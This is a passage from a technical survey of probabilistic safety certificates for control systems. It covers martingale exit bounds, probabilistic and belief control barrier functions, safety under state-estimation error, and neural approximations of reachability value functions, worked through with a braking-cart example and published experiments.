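$$Q_k = \exp\Big(\gamma S_k - k\,(e^\gamma - 1 - \gamma)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\Big)$$

is a supermartingale that starts at 1. To leave the safe set within $N$ steps, the system must make $S_k$ exceed $\lambda$, and $Q_k$ is then at least $\exp(\gamma\lambda - (e^\gamma-1-\gamma)\nu)$. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of this by $\exp((e^\gamma-1-\gamma)\nu - \gamma\lambda)$. The choice $\gamma = \ln(1+\lambda/\nu)$ makes this smallest and gives the formula above.

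In the earlier case, let the run last 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step and a largest drop of 1. Then $\lambda = 5$, $\nu = 1$, and the bound is $e^5/6^6$, or about 0.3%. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Case | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.1, no expected decline | 50% | 0.3% |
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 50% | 10% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 50% | 63% |
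| Expected decline of 0.03 per step | 80% | 27% |
| $\alpha = 0.99$ instead of 1 | 82% | 33% |

Freedman's bound loses to Ville's when the noise is strong. Cosner and colleagues prove that theirs is at least as good whenever $\alpha^N h(x_0)$ is at least $N\sigma^2/\Delta$ and lies about $2.6\,\Delta$ or more below the cap $M$. The last row shows the cost of the freedom that a CBF normally gives a controller. A filter that lets the expected margin shrink by 1% per step can guarantee little after a hundred steps. (A sharper count of the variance, which the paper also gives, lowers the 33% to 15%.)

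The exit probability depends on the distribution of the noise. If the margin usually rises slightly and occasionally drops by a full unit, about 0.05% of runs fail. If the noise consists of many small disturbances with a bell-shaped distribution, fewer than one run in a million fails. Freedman's bound of 0.3% has to hold for both kinds of noise.

Normally distributed noise has no largest drop, so the formula does not apply to it, but the method does. The average of $e^{\gamma s}$ is then known exactly, and the result is

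$$\Pr(\text{exit within } N \text{ steps}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{h(x_0)^2}{2N\sigma^2}\right),$$

or about 4 in a million for the same numbers. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) uses an exponential supermartingale of this kind, and *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* applies Ville's inequality to one for Brownian noise.

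For the cart, this bound is almost as good as the exact calculation. Full braking from 4 m/s keeps the expected margin $p - v^2/4$ nearly constant, and the independent pushes, each with standard deviation 1/6 m/s², give the total change in margin a standard deviation of 8.6 centimetres. With this value in place of $\sigma\sqrt N$, the exponential bound reaches 1% at a margin of about 26 centimetres. The cart therefore needs a gap of 4.26 metres, compared with 4.21 from the recursion and 5.71 from the worst-case method. The calculation needs no grid, but it assumes that the cart brakes fully throughout.

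### Simulations and a walking robot

Cosner and colleagues first tested their bound on the system $x_{k+1} = 0.99\,x_k + d_k$, with $h = x$ and random disturbances between $-1$ and $1$. They used a uniform distribution, a truncated normal distribution, and a distribution that takes the value $-1$ with probability 1/6 and $0.2$ otherwise. All three have a variance of at most 1/3, though the paper states this limit for the standard deviation. A worst-case analysis guarantees only that the state never falls below $-100$. Freedman's bound also limits the probability of falling below any level between the starting state and $-100$. For example, a state that starts at zero drops below $-40$ within 100 steps with probability at most 0.3%. In simulations of up to 400 steps, with 1,000 samples for each distribution, the bound stayed above the observed frequencies but was conservative.

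The second test simulated a two-legged robot walking past a round obstacle at three steps per second. The model treats the robot as an inverted pendulum, and the controller decides where to put each foot. The margin is the distance to the obstacle, which has no upper limit, so Ville's bound doesn't apply. Cosner and colleagues ran 5,000 trials and compared the failure rate with their theoretical bound for several disturbance sizes and values of $\alpha$. They concede that the bound may not be tight.

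As a rough example, suppose the robot is 1 metre from the obstacle, a random push moves it by up to 10 centimetres per step in any direction, and the filter keeps the expected distance constant for 30 steps. The paper's constants put the largest drop at 5/3 of the largest push and the variance at half the square of that push, which gives a bound of 8%. For an obstacle much larger than the pushes, the largest drop is about one push and the variance a quarter of its square, which gives a bound of 0.8%. The actual probability is below 0.03%, so most of the remaining gap comes from the inequality itself.

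If the noise adds to the state and never exceeds $d_{\max}$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $\Delta = 2L\,d_{\max}$ and $\sigma = L\,d_{\max}$ are always large enough, so the designer can set these constants without knowing anything else about the distribution. But the filter also relies on the mean, and an error there matters much more. In the table above, an expected decline of 0.03 per step, less than a third of the standard deviation, raises the bound from 0.3% to 27%, and a designer who overlooks the decline will still report 0.3%.

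Dependence between disturbances can cause the same error. The theorems allow dependent disturbances, but the condition on the average must hold given everything that has happened so far. A filter that assumes an average disturbance of zero violates this condition on a steady slope, because earlier disturbances predict later ones.

### A probability for every step

Another approach bounds the chance of a bad step directly. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner, Cosner and Ames require that at every state with $h \ge 0$ some command achieves

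$$\Pr\big(h(x_{k+1}) \ge \alpha\,h(x_k)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

Then a machine that is safe now will still be safe after the next step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If each disturbance is independent of the past, these probabilities multiply, and the machine stays safe for $N$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^N$. To keep the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ can be at most $1 - 0.99^{1/1000}$, or about $10^{-5}$.

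Checking such a small probability requires the tail of the distribution, which engineers seldom know. Mestres and colleagues give four conditions that need less information. Let the surplus be $h(x_{k+1}) - \alpha\,h(x_k)$, which must not be negative.

- The *Markov* condition uses the mean. If the surplus can never exceed $b$, its mean must be at least $b(1-\epsilon)$.
- The *Cantelli* condition uses the mean and the standard deviation. The mean must be at least $\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$ standard deviations above zero.
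- The *Hoeffding* condition replaces the mean in the Markov condition with an average over recorded disturbances and adds an allowance for sampling error.
- The *scenario* condition requires a command whose surplus is not negative under any of the recorded disturbances.

The last two hold only with some confidence, because the recorded disturbances might be unrepresentative. For 99% confidence over 1,000 steps, the proof allows each step a share of $10^{-5}$. The demands at a risk of $10^{-5}$ per step are then:

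| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Markov | mean surplus at least 99.999% of its maximum |
| Cantelli | mean surplus at least 315 standard deviations |
| Normal distribution assumed | mean surplus at least 4.3 standard deviations |
| Hoeffding | about 64 billion samples, if the random part has a range of $b$ |
| Scenario, one input | about 1.15 million samples |

At 4 m/s, the change in the cart's margin from one push has a standard deviation of about 3.25 centimetres. Cantelli's condition therefore requires a mean surplus of 10 metres, while the normal assumption requires 14 centimetres. Cantelli's inequality cannot be improved using only the mean and variance, because some distribution with those values concentrates its risk in a rare, enormous drop. The normal figure depends on the normal distribution being accurate for drops that occur once in 100,000 steps.

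The cart cannot meet the definition because, at the boundary of its safe set, full braking keeps the margin unchanged on average, and about half of all pushes take it below zero. The approach suits machines that can regain their margin within one step, or designs that use a smaller safe set.

The sample-based guarantees also rely on a confidence level derived for a fixed state. The proof applies it to the states that the machine visits, but those states depend on the controller, which depends on the samples. Drawing fresh samples at each step would fix this problem.

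In simulation, Mestres and colleagues steered a four-legged robot along a corridor 1 metre wide, with random sideways pushes and a permitted risk of 10% per step. Over 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. Up to 88% of runs could therefore fail without violating the guarantee, but far fewer of the 400 simulated runs did. Mestres and colleagues attribute the gap partly to limited knowledge of the noise and partly to treating each step separately.

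The reported noise standard deviation at which each condition first has no solution is 0.03 for Markov, 0.13 for Hoeffding, 0.16 for Cantelli and 0.21 for scenarios. The Markov figure looks wrong, because the Hoeffding condition adds an allowance to the Markov condition and should fail first. Recalculating from the stated conditions for the middle of the corridor gives limits of about 0.15 for Markov and 0.22 for Cantelli. The published figures for both are consistent with using the standard deviation in place of the variance in one term.

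In a hardware test, a Unitree GO2 robot had to walk at 1 m/s along a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with slippery plates on a ramp that slanted sideways. An external camera system measured its position. Without a filter, or with an ordinary CBF filter that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of the safe region. With the Hoeffding filter, which used data from 5,000 steps on the course, the robot succeeded in four of five runs. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 99%. The ramp also pushed the robot steadily to one side, so a filter that corrected only for the average push might have done well too.

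### Several functions in place of one

The bound is loose partly because software searches for $B$ only among polynomials of a fixed degree, and even the best of these may give a bound far from the true exit probability. Oumer and colleagues relax the conditions on $B$ so that simpler polynomials satisfy them.

A *k-inductive* barrier $B$ may rise by up to $c$ on average in one step, as long as it does not rise on average over $k$ steps. The proof splits each run into $k$ interleaved sequences, each containing every $k$-th state, then applies Ville's inequality to each sequence and adds the $k$ bounds. If $B$ starts at no more than $\eta$, the resulting bound on the exit probability is $k\eta + k(k-1)c/2$.

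An *interpolation-inspired* barrier uses a different function for each of the first few steps. The expected value of $B_1$ after the first step must be at most a fixed multiple of $B_0$ before it, and each later function is bounded in the same way by the one before it. Only the last function has to be a supermartingale. The two ideas can also be combined.

Oumer and colleagues give the example $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + 0.05\,w_k$, where $w_k$ is standard normal noise. The state starts between 2 and 2.3 and must avoid the interval from 1.6 to 1.9. A single cubic polynomial barrier guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.6%, and one of degree ten guarantees at least 38.9%. Two cubics raise the bound to 14.1%, and the combined method with four cubics raises it to 49.5%.

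All of these bounds are far above the true probability of failure. The first step takes the state to around 1.0 to 1.15, past the unsafe interval and at least nine standard deviations below it, so the true probability is about $10^{-19}$. The bounds are loose because $B$ must be at least 1 at 1.9 and very small at 2, and a low-degree polynomial cannot drop that fast.

The extra functions made more difference in two larger examples. For a predator-prey model with two variables, the search found no single barrier up to degree eight, but two polynomials of degree five gave 85.6% in 14 seconds. For a model with four variables, it again found no single barrier, but three polynomials of degree six gave 99.97% in three and a half minutes.

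### Barriers made of constant pieces

A function with jumps can be 1 on an obstacle and nearly 0 beside it. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, divide the safe set into cells and give $B$ a constant value $b_i$ on each. The expected next value is then a weighted sum of these constants, with no polynomial to average over the noise. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from cell $i$ to cell $j$, and $p_{iu}$ the probability of moving to the unsafe region, the condition is

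$$\sum_j b_j\,p_{ij} + p_{iu} \le b_i + c.$$

As in a finite abstraction, the condition must hold for all probabilities between computed limits. The software minimises the bound $\eta + cN$ under the least favourable of these probabilities, where $\eta$ is the largest $b_i$ among the starting cells. Mazouz and colleagues turn this min-max problem into a single linear program with the same solution. They also give two faster methods, one that collects counterexamples and one that uses gradient descent.

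One test system had two state variables and had to avoid two small square obstacles for 10 steps. A sum-of-squares polynomial barrier of degree 30 guaranteed a safety probability of 7.5% after 197 seconds of computation. A neural network barrier guaranteed 93% after an hour, and a piecewise constant barrier guaranteed the same after 69 seconds. For a drone model with six variables and obstacles, the sum-of-squares method gave no guarantee, while the piecewise constant method guaranteed 90%.

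The number of cells, like the number of points in a grid, grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a drone model with eight variables, 128,000 cells amount to only four or five divisions per variable. The computation took almost 11 hours and guaranteed a safety probability of at least 56%, although about 95% of simulated runs were safe.

Once the cells and the limits on $p_{ij}$ are available, the recursion with the least favourable probabilities gives a bound at least as tight as the barrier's, because by induction its exit probability with $n$ steps left is never more than $b_i + cn$. The barrier's advantage is that a single function covers every horizon and is easy to recheck. It can also be used to design a controller. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) finds the barrier and controller together through one linear program. *StochasticBarrier.jl*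 (2026) provides software for both the sum-of-squares and the piecewise constant searches, for systems with normally distributed noise of known variance.

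## Sensing noise: certificates applied to an estimated state

Every filter so far evaluates its certificate at the true state. On a real cart, the filter has only an estimate $\hat x$ of the state, which an *estimator* (also called an observer) computes from sensor readings. If the estimate is wrong, the filter can pass an unsafe command even when the certificate is correct everywhere.

### The right certificate at the wrong state

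Suppose the estimator reports a gap of 6 metres and a speed of 4 m/s. The margin $h = p - v^2/4$ is then 2 metres, and a CBF filter with a rate of 1 per second requires braking at 1 m/s². If the cart is really 5.5 metres from the wall and moving at 4.2 m/s, the margin is only 1.09 metres and the inequality requires 1.48 m/s².

That cart can still stop, but the same error closer to the wall makes it hit the wall. If the estimate puts the cart 4.5 metres away at 4 m/s, the filter computes half a metre of margin. The cart is actually 4 metres away and moving at 4.2 m/s, so it needs 4.41 metres to stop.

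The obvious remedy is to subtract the largest effect the error can have. At an estimated 4 m/s, that effect is 91 centimetres, of which 50 come from the error in the gap and 41 from the error in the speed. At 6 m/s it is 111 centimetres, because an error in the speed matters more when the cart is moving faster.

A margin that covers the error now may not cover it a second later. Suppose the speed is exact, but the estimated gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Wheel slip also shifts the true gap at random, typically by 10 centimetres in one second and 14 in two. A fixed margin of 30 centimetres covers the present error in all but 0.13% of cases. But if the cart starts braking fully at 4 m/s, an estimated 4.3 metres from the wall, it takes two seconds to stop. By then the standard deviation has grown to 17 centimetres, and the chance that the cart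 is past the wall is about 4%. New measurements during the stop don't help, because the cart is already braking as hard as it can.

### Covering every state that fits the reading

If the error has a known bound, the filter can look for one command that satisfies the CBF inequality at every state compatible with the estimate. For a reading of 6 metres and 4 m/s, with errors of up to 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s, the worst such state is 5.5 metres and 4.2 m/s, so braking at 1.48 m/s² is enough.

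For a more complicated $h$, that search is hard to run many times a second. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with a condition that the filter evaluates only at the estimate:

$$\nabla h \cdot f + (\nabla h \cdot g)\,u - \epsilon\,\big(L_1 + L_2 + L_3\|u\|\big) \ge -\alpha(h).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state. The constants $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how much $\nabla h \cdot f$, $\alpha(h)$ and $\nabla h \cdot g$ can change per unit of that distance. The penalty grows with the size of the command because the command multiplies any error in $\nabla h \cdot g$. The optimisation problem is no longer a quadratic program, but it is still convex and fast to solve.

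The penalty adds three worst cases that need not occur at the same state. For the cart at speeds up to 5 m/s, the constants are 1, 2.69 and 0.5, and the error of 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s corresponds to a distance of 0.54. The condition therefore requires braking at 2.30 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver, although 1.67 m/s² would be enough for every state within that distance.

The method assumes that a single noise-free measurement, such as a camera image, determines the whole state. All the error then comes from an imperfect map from images to states, and a bound on that error must be known. One image of a wall shows the distance but not the speed, so the method would not apply to the cart. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the assumed errors as static and bounded, which leaves open what happens when a network receives unfamiliar images.

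Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle, an ordinary CBF filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, while the new filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and pitch. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter assumed, so strictly speaking the theorem did not apply.

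The condition also gives the largest tolerable perception error at each state, so engineers can use it as a specification for the perception system. Dean and colleagues use these limits to decide where to collect more training images.

### When no single command is safe

Braking helps the approaching cart at every possible state, but other systems may need opposite commands at two states that the filter can't tell apart. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example $\dot x = x + u$, where $x$ must stay between $-1$ and $1$. If the estimate is 0 and the error can be as large as 1, the state may be at 1, which requires $u \le -1$, or at $-1$, which requires $u \ge 1$. With $h = 1 - x^2$ and a rate of 1, no single command at this estimate satisfies the barrier condition for every possible state once the error bound exceeds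 about 0.58.

A filter that accounts for every possible state can still lead the system to an estimate for which no command satisfies the inequality at all of those states. In the paper's second example, a system with two state variables must stay outside an ellipse, and each estimated variable can be wrong by up to 0.5. In simulation, the system reached such estimates from several starting points.

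Their remedy is to keep the system on one side of the obstacle. The command's effect on the margin, $\nabla h \cdot g$, is positive on one side of the ellipse and negative on the other. A second barrier keeps the system where it is positive, and there a large enough command satisfies both barriers whatever the error. Some systems need a third barrier to protect the second, and so on. The chain ends if one of the repeated derivatives of $h$ along $g$ keeps the right sign throughout the set. The added barriers shrink the safe set, and the proof assumes unlimited control, so it does not cover a machine whose actuators saturate.

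### Designing the estimator and the filter together

An estimator that combines measurements over time can recover quantities that no single reading contains, such as the cart's speed, and its error usually shrinks after the start. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, use this in the filter. They assume known bounds on the disturbances and the sensor noise, and an estimator with a guaranteed error limit $M(t)$ that never grows. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the true state is safe whenever

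$$h(\hat x) - L\,M(t) \ge 0.$$

The filter uses the left-hand side as its barrier. It can calculate how this quantity will change from the estimator's update rule, which gives the change in $\hat x$ for a given command and the latest measurement. If the limit on the cart's gap error falls from 1 metre to 10 centimetres, the reserved margin falls with it.

Agrawal and Panagou also show that if the error limit $M(t)$ shrinks faster than $h$ is allowed to fall, the ordinary inequality at the estimate is enough, provided the initial margin covers the initial error. The filter then doesn't need to know $M(t)$ during operation. But this requires $M(t)$ to shrink to zero, which is impossible with persistent sensor noise.

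When an estimator provides only a set containing the true state, the second method searches for one command that works for every state in the set, so the problem of conflicting commands can return.

Later designs relax other requirements. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines an estimator whose error is bounded with backup manoeuvres that respect actuator limits. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) covers linear systems. It estimates only the quantities that appear in the barrier conditions and needs only a one-sided error bound. A one-sided bound makes sense for the cart because underestimating the margin only delays it, while overestimating the margin can cause a crash.

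### Checking a finished controller with its estimator

It is tempting to add the estimation error to the disturbances in the Hamilton-Jacobi game. This doesn't work, because the control in that game responds to the true state. The difficulty disappears if the controller is already fixed. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the controller $\pi$ and its estimator as part of the machine. No control is left to choose, and the Hamiltonian becomes

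$$\min_{d,\,e}\ \nabla V \cdot f\big(x,\ \pi(x+e),\ d\big),$$

where the error $e$ can take any value in a known bounded set at every instant.

The RoVer-CoRe method was applied to an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway that extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from camera images. The computation proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stay within a bound that covers 99.68% of those in a test set of simulated images. With slightly wider bounds, the controller was unsafe, but other settings of its two gains passed.

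The 99.68% is the share of individual images whose errors stay within the bound. If the aircraft takes ten images a second and their errors are independent, the chance that all 200 images in a 20-second trip stay within the bound is about 53%. Errors in successive images tend to be similar, so breaches would probably be rarer but last longer.

In a second study, a lunar rover navigates in the dark, and its position error grows by up to 10 centimetres per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues calculate how long the rover can drive without light before the error could lead it to a state where it cannot avoid a collision even with perfect sensing. They also searched for these unsafe states by simulating 10,000 runs with random errors from each state, but missed many of them because a collision often requires a long series of errors in the same harmful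 direction, which random sampling rarely produces.

### Barriers on a belief

Most robots use a *Kalman filter*, which computes a state estimate and its uncertainty. The uncertainty is expressed as a *covariance matrix* $\Sigma$, with the variance of each error on the diagonal and the covariances between errors off the diagonal. Together, the estimate and $\Sigma$ form the *belief*. Under the filter's assumptions, the true state is normally distributed around the estimate with covariance $\Sigma$.

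Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, define the barrier function on the belief, which is the probability distribution over the state. To keep the chance of being in the failure set at or below 1%, the estimated margin must be at least 2.33 times its standard deviation. If the errors in the cart's position and speed are independent, with standard deviations of 20 centimetres and 0.1 m/s, the required margin at 4 m/s is about 66 centimetres.

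Between measurements the belief changes predictably, so an ordinary CBF filter can keep it in the safe set. Each measurement makes the belief jump. In one example, a drone's position has a variance of 0.3, the sensor noise has a variance of 0.1, and the belief is exactly on the 1% boundary. The next measurement has a 9% chance of moving the belief out of the safe set.

Here a reading only 1.34 standard deviations from the expected one is enough to cause such an exit, although Vahs and colleagues attribute these exits to outlier measurements. Some exits are unavoidable because the chance of collision, averaged over all possible measurements, has to stay at 1%, so readings that lower it must be offset by others that raise it. Vahs and colleagues therefore shrink the safe set until the chance of an exit at each measurement is below a chosen level.

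In 100 simulated runs past a round obstacle, the filter with the shrunken set had no collisions and the filter without it had one. Two earlier methods had three each, a difference that could be due to chance. One of these methods closely resembles Clark's extension to noisy sensors, which relies on the refuted theorem. Vahs and colleagues attribute that method's collisions to the gaps between measurements, but it may never have had a valid guarantee.

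They also flew a small quadcopter through a U-shaped corridor while the sensor noise and measurement rate changed. All 20 runs with the belief filter avoided collisions, but an ordinary CBF filter that used only the estimate did not keep the drone safe. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends belief barriers to an unknown and changing number of moving objects, using a cloud of samples instead of the normal distribution.

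### Reachability over beliefs

A belief barrier, like any CBF, needs a valid certificate to start from, and it reacts only to the current uncertainty. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Himanshu Paudel and Javier Borquez instead use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the safe set of beliefs. The state of their game contains the quantities the controller measures exactly, its estimates of the rest, and the entries of $\Sigma$.

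The estimate follows the model of the motion plus a correction,

$$\dot{\hat x} = (\text{predicted motion}) + K e,$$

where the *innovation* $e$ is the difference between the actual measurement and the expected one, and $K$ determines how strongly the estimator reacts to it. A surprising measurement can suddenly move the estimate towards an obstacle. Paudel and Borquez therefore let an adversary choose the innovation, within limits that depend on the uncertainty:

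$$|e_i| \le \kappa\sqrt{S_{ii}}, \qquad S = C\Sigma C^\top + R.$$

The matrix $C$ describes which quantities the sensor measures, $R$ describes the sensor noise, and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. The game includes an equation of motion for the covariance, which grows with random disturbances and shrinks as measurements arrive.

They also enlarge the failure set. If $\ell(\hat p)$ is the distance from the estimated position $\hat p$ to the obstacle, the game uses the margin

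$$\ell(\hat p) - \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the position error in its most uncertain direction. With $\kappa = 3$, the estimate has to stay at least three standard deviations from the obstacle. If the initial uncertainty and the random disturbances are both zero, the game becomes the ordinary one.

The theorem says that if $V$ is positive at the current belief, the true position is outside the failure set with probability at least

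$$1 - e^{-\kappa^2/2}$$

for a position in the plane. This is 86.5% for $\kappa = 2$ and 98.9% for $\kappa = 3$. To prove it, note that $V$ never exceeds the present margin. A positive $V$ therefore means that the estimate is more than $\kappa$ standard deviations from the obstacle, so a collision would require an error larger than that. The formula is the chance that a two-dimensional normal error is smaller.

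For the cart with slipping wheels, the sensor noise must be such that measurements hold the standard deviation of the gap at 10 centimetres. With $\kappa = 3$, the adversary can then shift the estimated gap by up to 42 centimetres per second. At 4 m/s, the game's certified gap is 5.19 metres, compared with 4.3 for the fixed margin. A gap of 4.52 metres would be enough to reduce the chance that the cart stops past the wall from 4% with the fixed margin to 0.13%. The fixed margin is too small because it doesn't account for how the error grows. The game is far too cautious because its adversary can make every measurement err in the worst direction.

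### Three simulated experiments

Paudel and Borquez compared their filter with an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter applied to the estimate, the same ordinary filter with each of two constant margins, and a belief CBF. They based one margin on the estimator's long-run uncertainty and the other on the largest uncertainty they considered.

- In the pursuit, one vehicle has to evade another that moves at the same speed and steers in the worst possible way. Each entry in the table represents 7,500 runs of five seconds, from 15 starting positions.
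- In the second experiment, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane flies towards a goal behind a round obstacle, in the worst wind. There were 2,000 runs per method and setting of $\kappa$.
- In the third, a car passes an obstacle while driving away from a radio beacon. Its position measurements get worse with distance, and it never measures its heading. There were 2,000 runs per method.

| Collisions | Pursuit, initial variance 0.001 / 0.05 | Quadrotor, $\kappa$ = 2 / 3 | Car |
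|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31.4% / 25.4% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary filter | 30.4% / 24.3% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Long-run margin | 10.7% / 7.1% | 4.2% / 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Largest margin | 7.2% / 4.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| Belief CBF | 7.7% / 3.8% | 16.7% / 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Estimation-aware | 2.5% / 0.1% | 1.55% / 0% | 0% |

The ordinary filter hardly helps in the pursuit because it acts too late, on average 1.4 to 1.8 seconds into the run, while the estimation-aware filter acts after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Even without a filter, collisions become rarer as initial uncertainty increases, probably because the runs start just outside the estimation-aware unsafe set, which is larger when uncertainty is high.

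The advantage over constant margins is clear in the pursuit but smaller in the other two experiments. For the quadrotor, the largest constant margin with $\kappa = 2$ also prevented every collision and kept almost the same average distance from the obstacle as the estimation-aware filter with $\kappa = 3$ (52 centimetres against 49), although the estimation-aware filter changed the commands about 16% less. This experiment doesn't test adaptation to changing uncertainty, because the estimator's uncertainty starts at its long-run value and stays there.

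In the car test, the filter with the largest margin acted in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware filter. With the long-run margin, the filter also acted in 29% of time steps and changed the steering less, but it allowed three collisions in 2,000 runs. A designer who knows the typical uncertainty near the obstacle can therefore get most of the benefit from a constant margin, while the estimation-aware filter doesn't require that number in advance.

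### The price of the larger game

In the pursuit example, the estimation-aware unsafe set covers on average 13.6 times the area of the ordinary unsafe set at the lowest uncertainty and 37 times at the highest. The filter intervened in 91% to 100% of runs, although fewer than a third of runs without the filter ended in a collision. Paudel and Borquez chose large sensor noise to make the effect visible, so these figures would be lower for a better sensor.

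The belief also has many more variables than the state. The cart's belief has five: two estimates, two variances and a covariance. A grid with 100 points per variable would take 80 gigabytes, compared with 80 kilobytes for the cart's state. For the quadrotor and the car, the belief has nine variables, so Paudel and Borquez train neural networks to approximate $V$. In the pursuit, they could check the network against a grid for one family of beliefs, and the network marked 4% to 8.5% of the unsafe set as safe. The theorem doesn't account for these errors.

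It also requires the estimator to report its uncertainty correctly. If the true standard deviation is twice the reported one, the permitted chance of collision at $\kappa = 3$ rises from 1.1% to 32%.

The game keeps $V$ positive only if every innovation stays within its limit, but the real innovation is unbounded. In the continuous-time model of the pursuit, the innovation's average over a hundredth of a second has a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the limit is at most 0.95. A brief burst of large innovations can therefore carry the belief out of the certified set whatever the filter does.

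Even if the belief stays certified, the 98.9% applies to each instant rather than to a whole run, so the 2.5% collision rate in the pursuit is compatible with the theorem. Paudel and Borquez leave a guarantee for whole trajectories to future work.

### From an instant to a whole run

One way to get such a guarantee is to measure the error over complete runs. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one without assuming a particular distribution. They recorded the largest estimation error in each of 500 test runs, and the 476th smallest was 0.0742. In a new run, the error stays below this value at all sampling times with probability at least 95%.

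The bound uses only the largest error from each run, so it covers all 250 time steps at once and holds however the errors within a run depend on one another.

Jahanshahi and Chen then enlarge the obstacles by the error bound, plus an allowance for the error's growth between samples, and compute a control barrier-value function for the estimate. If the filter enforces the resulting safety condition, the true state stays safe for the whole horizon with probability at least 95%. In their simulation, a vehicle with four state variables passed between round obstacles using only noisy position measurements. Their limit on the error's growth is too low, because the permitted disturbance alone can change the speed error about ten times as fast. Over one step of 0.02 seconds, the difference is at most about a centimetre.

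The guarantee requires test runs in which engineers know the true state, for example from an external camera system. It also requires the test runs and the new run to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Changing the filter can break exchangeability, because it changes where the machine goes and therefore which errors occur. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration with each new filter until the bound converges.

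*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that if a camera is calibrated at selected positions instead of over whole runs, the error bound must hold at every possible state, since the machine doesn't know which one it is in. Calibrating over whole runs avoids this requirement, but the 95% guarantee is then an average over runs. If one run in twenty takes place in fog and the estimator fails on all of those runs, the bound can still be correct even though the filter may offer no protection on any foggy day.

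## Learned certificates and how they are checked

A system of three cars that must not collide has nine state variables, because each car has a two-dimensional position and a heading. A grid with 100 points per variable would need 8 million terabytes to store one copy of the value function, and nobody has a formula for a good CBF for this system either. For systems of this size, researchers train a neural network to approximate the certificate. Because the network is only an approximation, someone has to check it before using it in a filter.

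### Training on the reachability equation

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, needs no solved examples. The software draws random states and times, puts the network's output and slopes into the reachability equation, and measures the *residual*, the amount by which the result misses zero. For a system without disturbance, training minimises the average of

$$\left|\,\min\Big\{\ell(x) - V_\theta,\ \ \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + \max_u \nabla V_\theta \cdot f(x,u)\Big\}\right|,$$

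where $V_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. According to Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, the memory and computation required depend on how complicated the value function is, not on the size of a grid. DeepReach's networks are built from sine functions, so they have a slope everywhere, even where the true value function has a kink.

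*Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) trains the same kind of network on the equation for the control barrier-value function. The permitted rate $\gamma$ is an extra input, so an engineer can change it without retraining. The certificate is $\ell(x)$ plus the product of the remaining time and the network's output, so it is exactly right at the final time whatever the network outputs.

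For a single steered car, the exact set can be computed on a grid and compared with the learned one. After four and a half hours of training, the two sets overlapped in 97% to 98% of their combined volume, and most of the remainder was states that the learned set wrongly included. Training for the three cars took about seven hours.

### Learning from simulated experience

Reinforcement learning can fit a certificate even when nobody can write down the equations of motion. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, learn a function $Q(x,u,d)$. It estimates the worst margin that follows if the controller issues $u$ in state $x$, the disturbance is $d$, and both sides play well afterwards. After each simulated step to a new state $x'$, training moves $Q(x,u,d)$ towards

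$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(x') + \lambda \min\big\{\ell(x'),\ Q(x',u',d')\big\}.$$

Two more networks supply the next moves $u'$ and $d'$. One learns to raise $Q$ and the other to lower it.

With $\lambda = 1$, this would be the dynamic programming step of reachability. A discount $\lambda$ slightly below 1 makes repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it makes the certificate optimistic, because it mixes the present margin into a score that should depend only on the worst margin. For the cart with ten steps a second and $\lambda = 0.99$, even an exact solution would mark 3.76 metres as safe at 4 m/s, although the cart needs 4 metres. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the error shrinks to about 2.5 centimetres.

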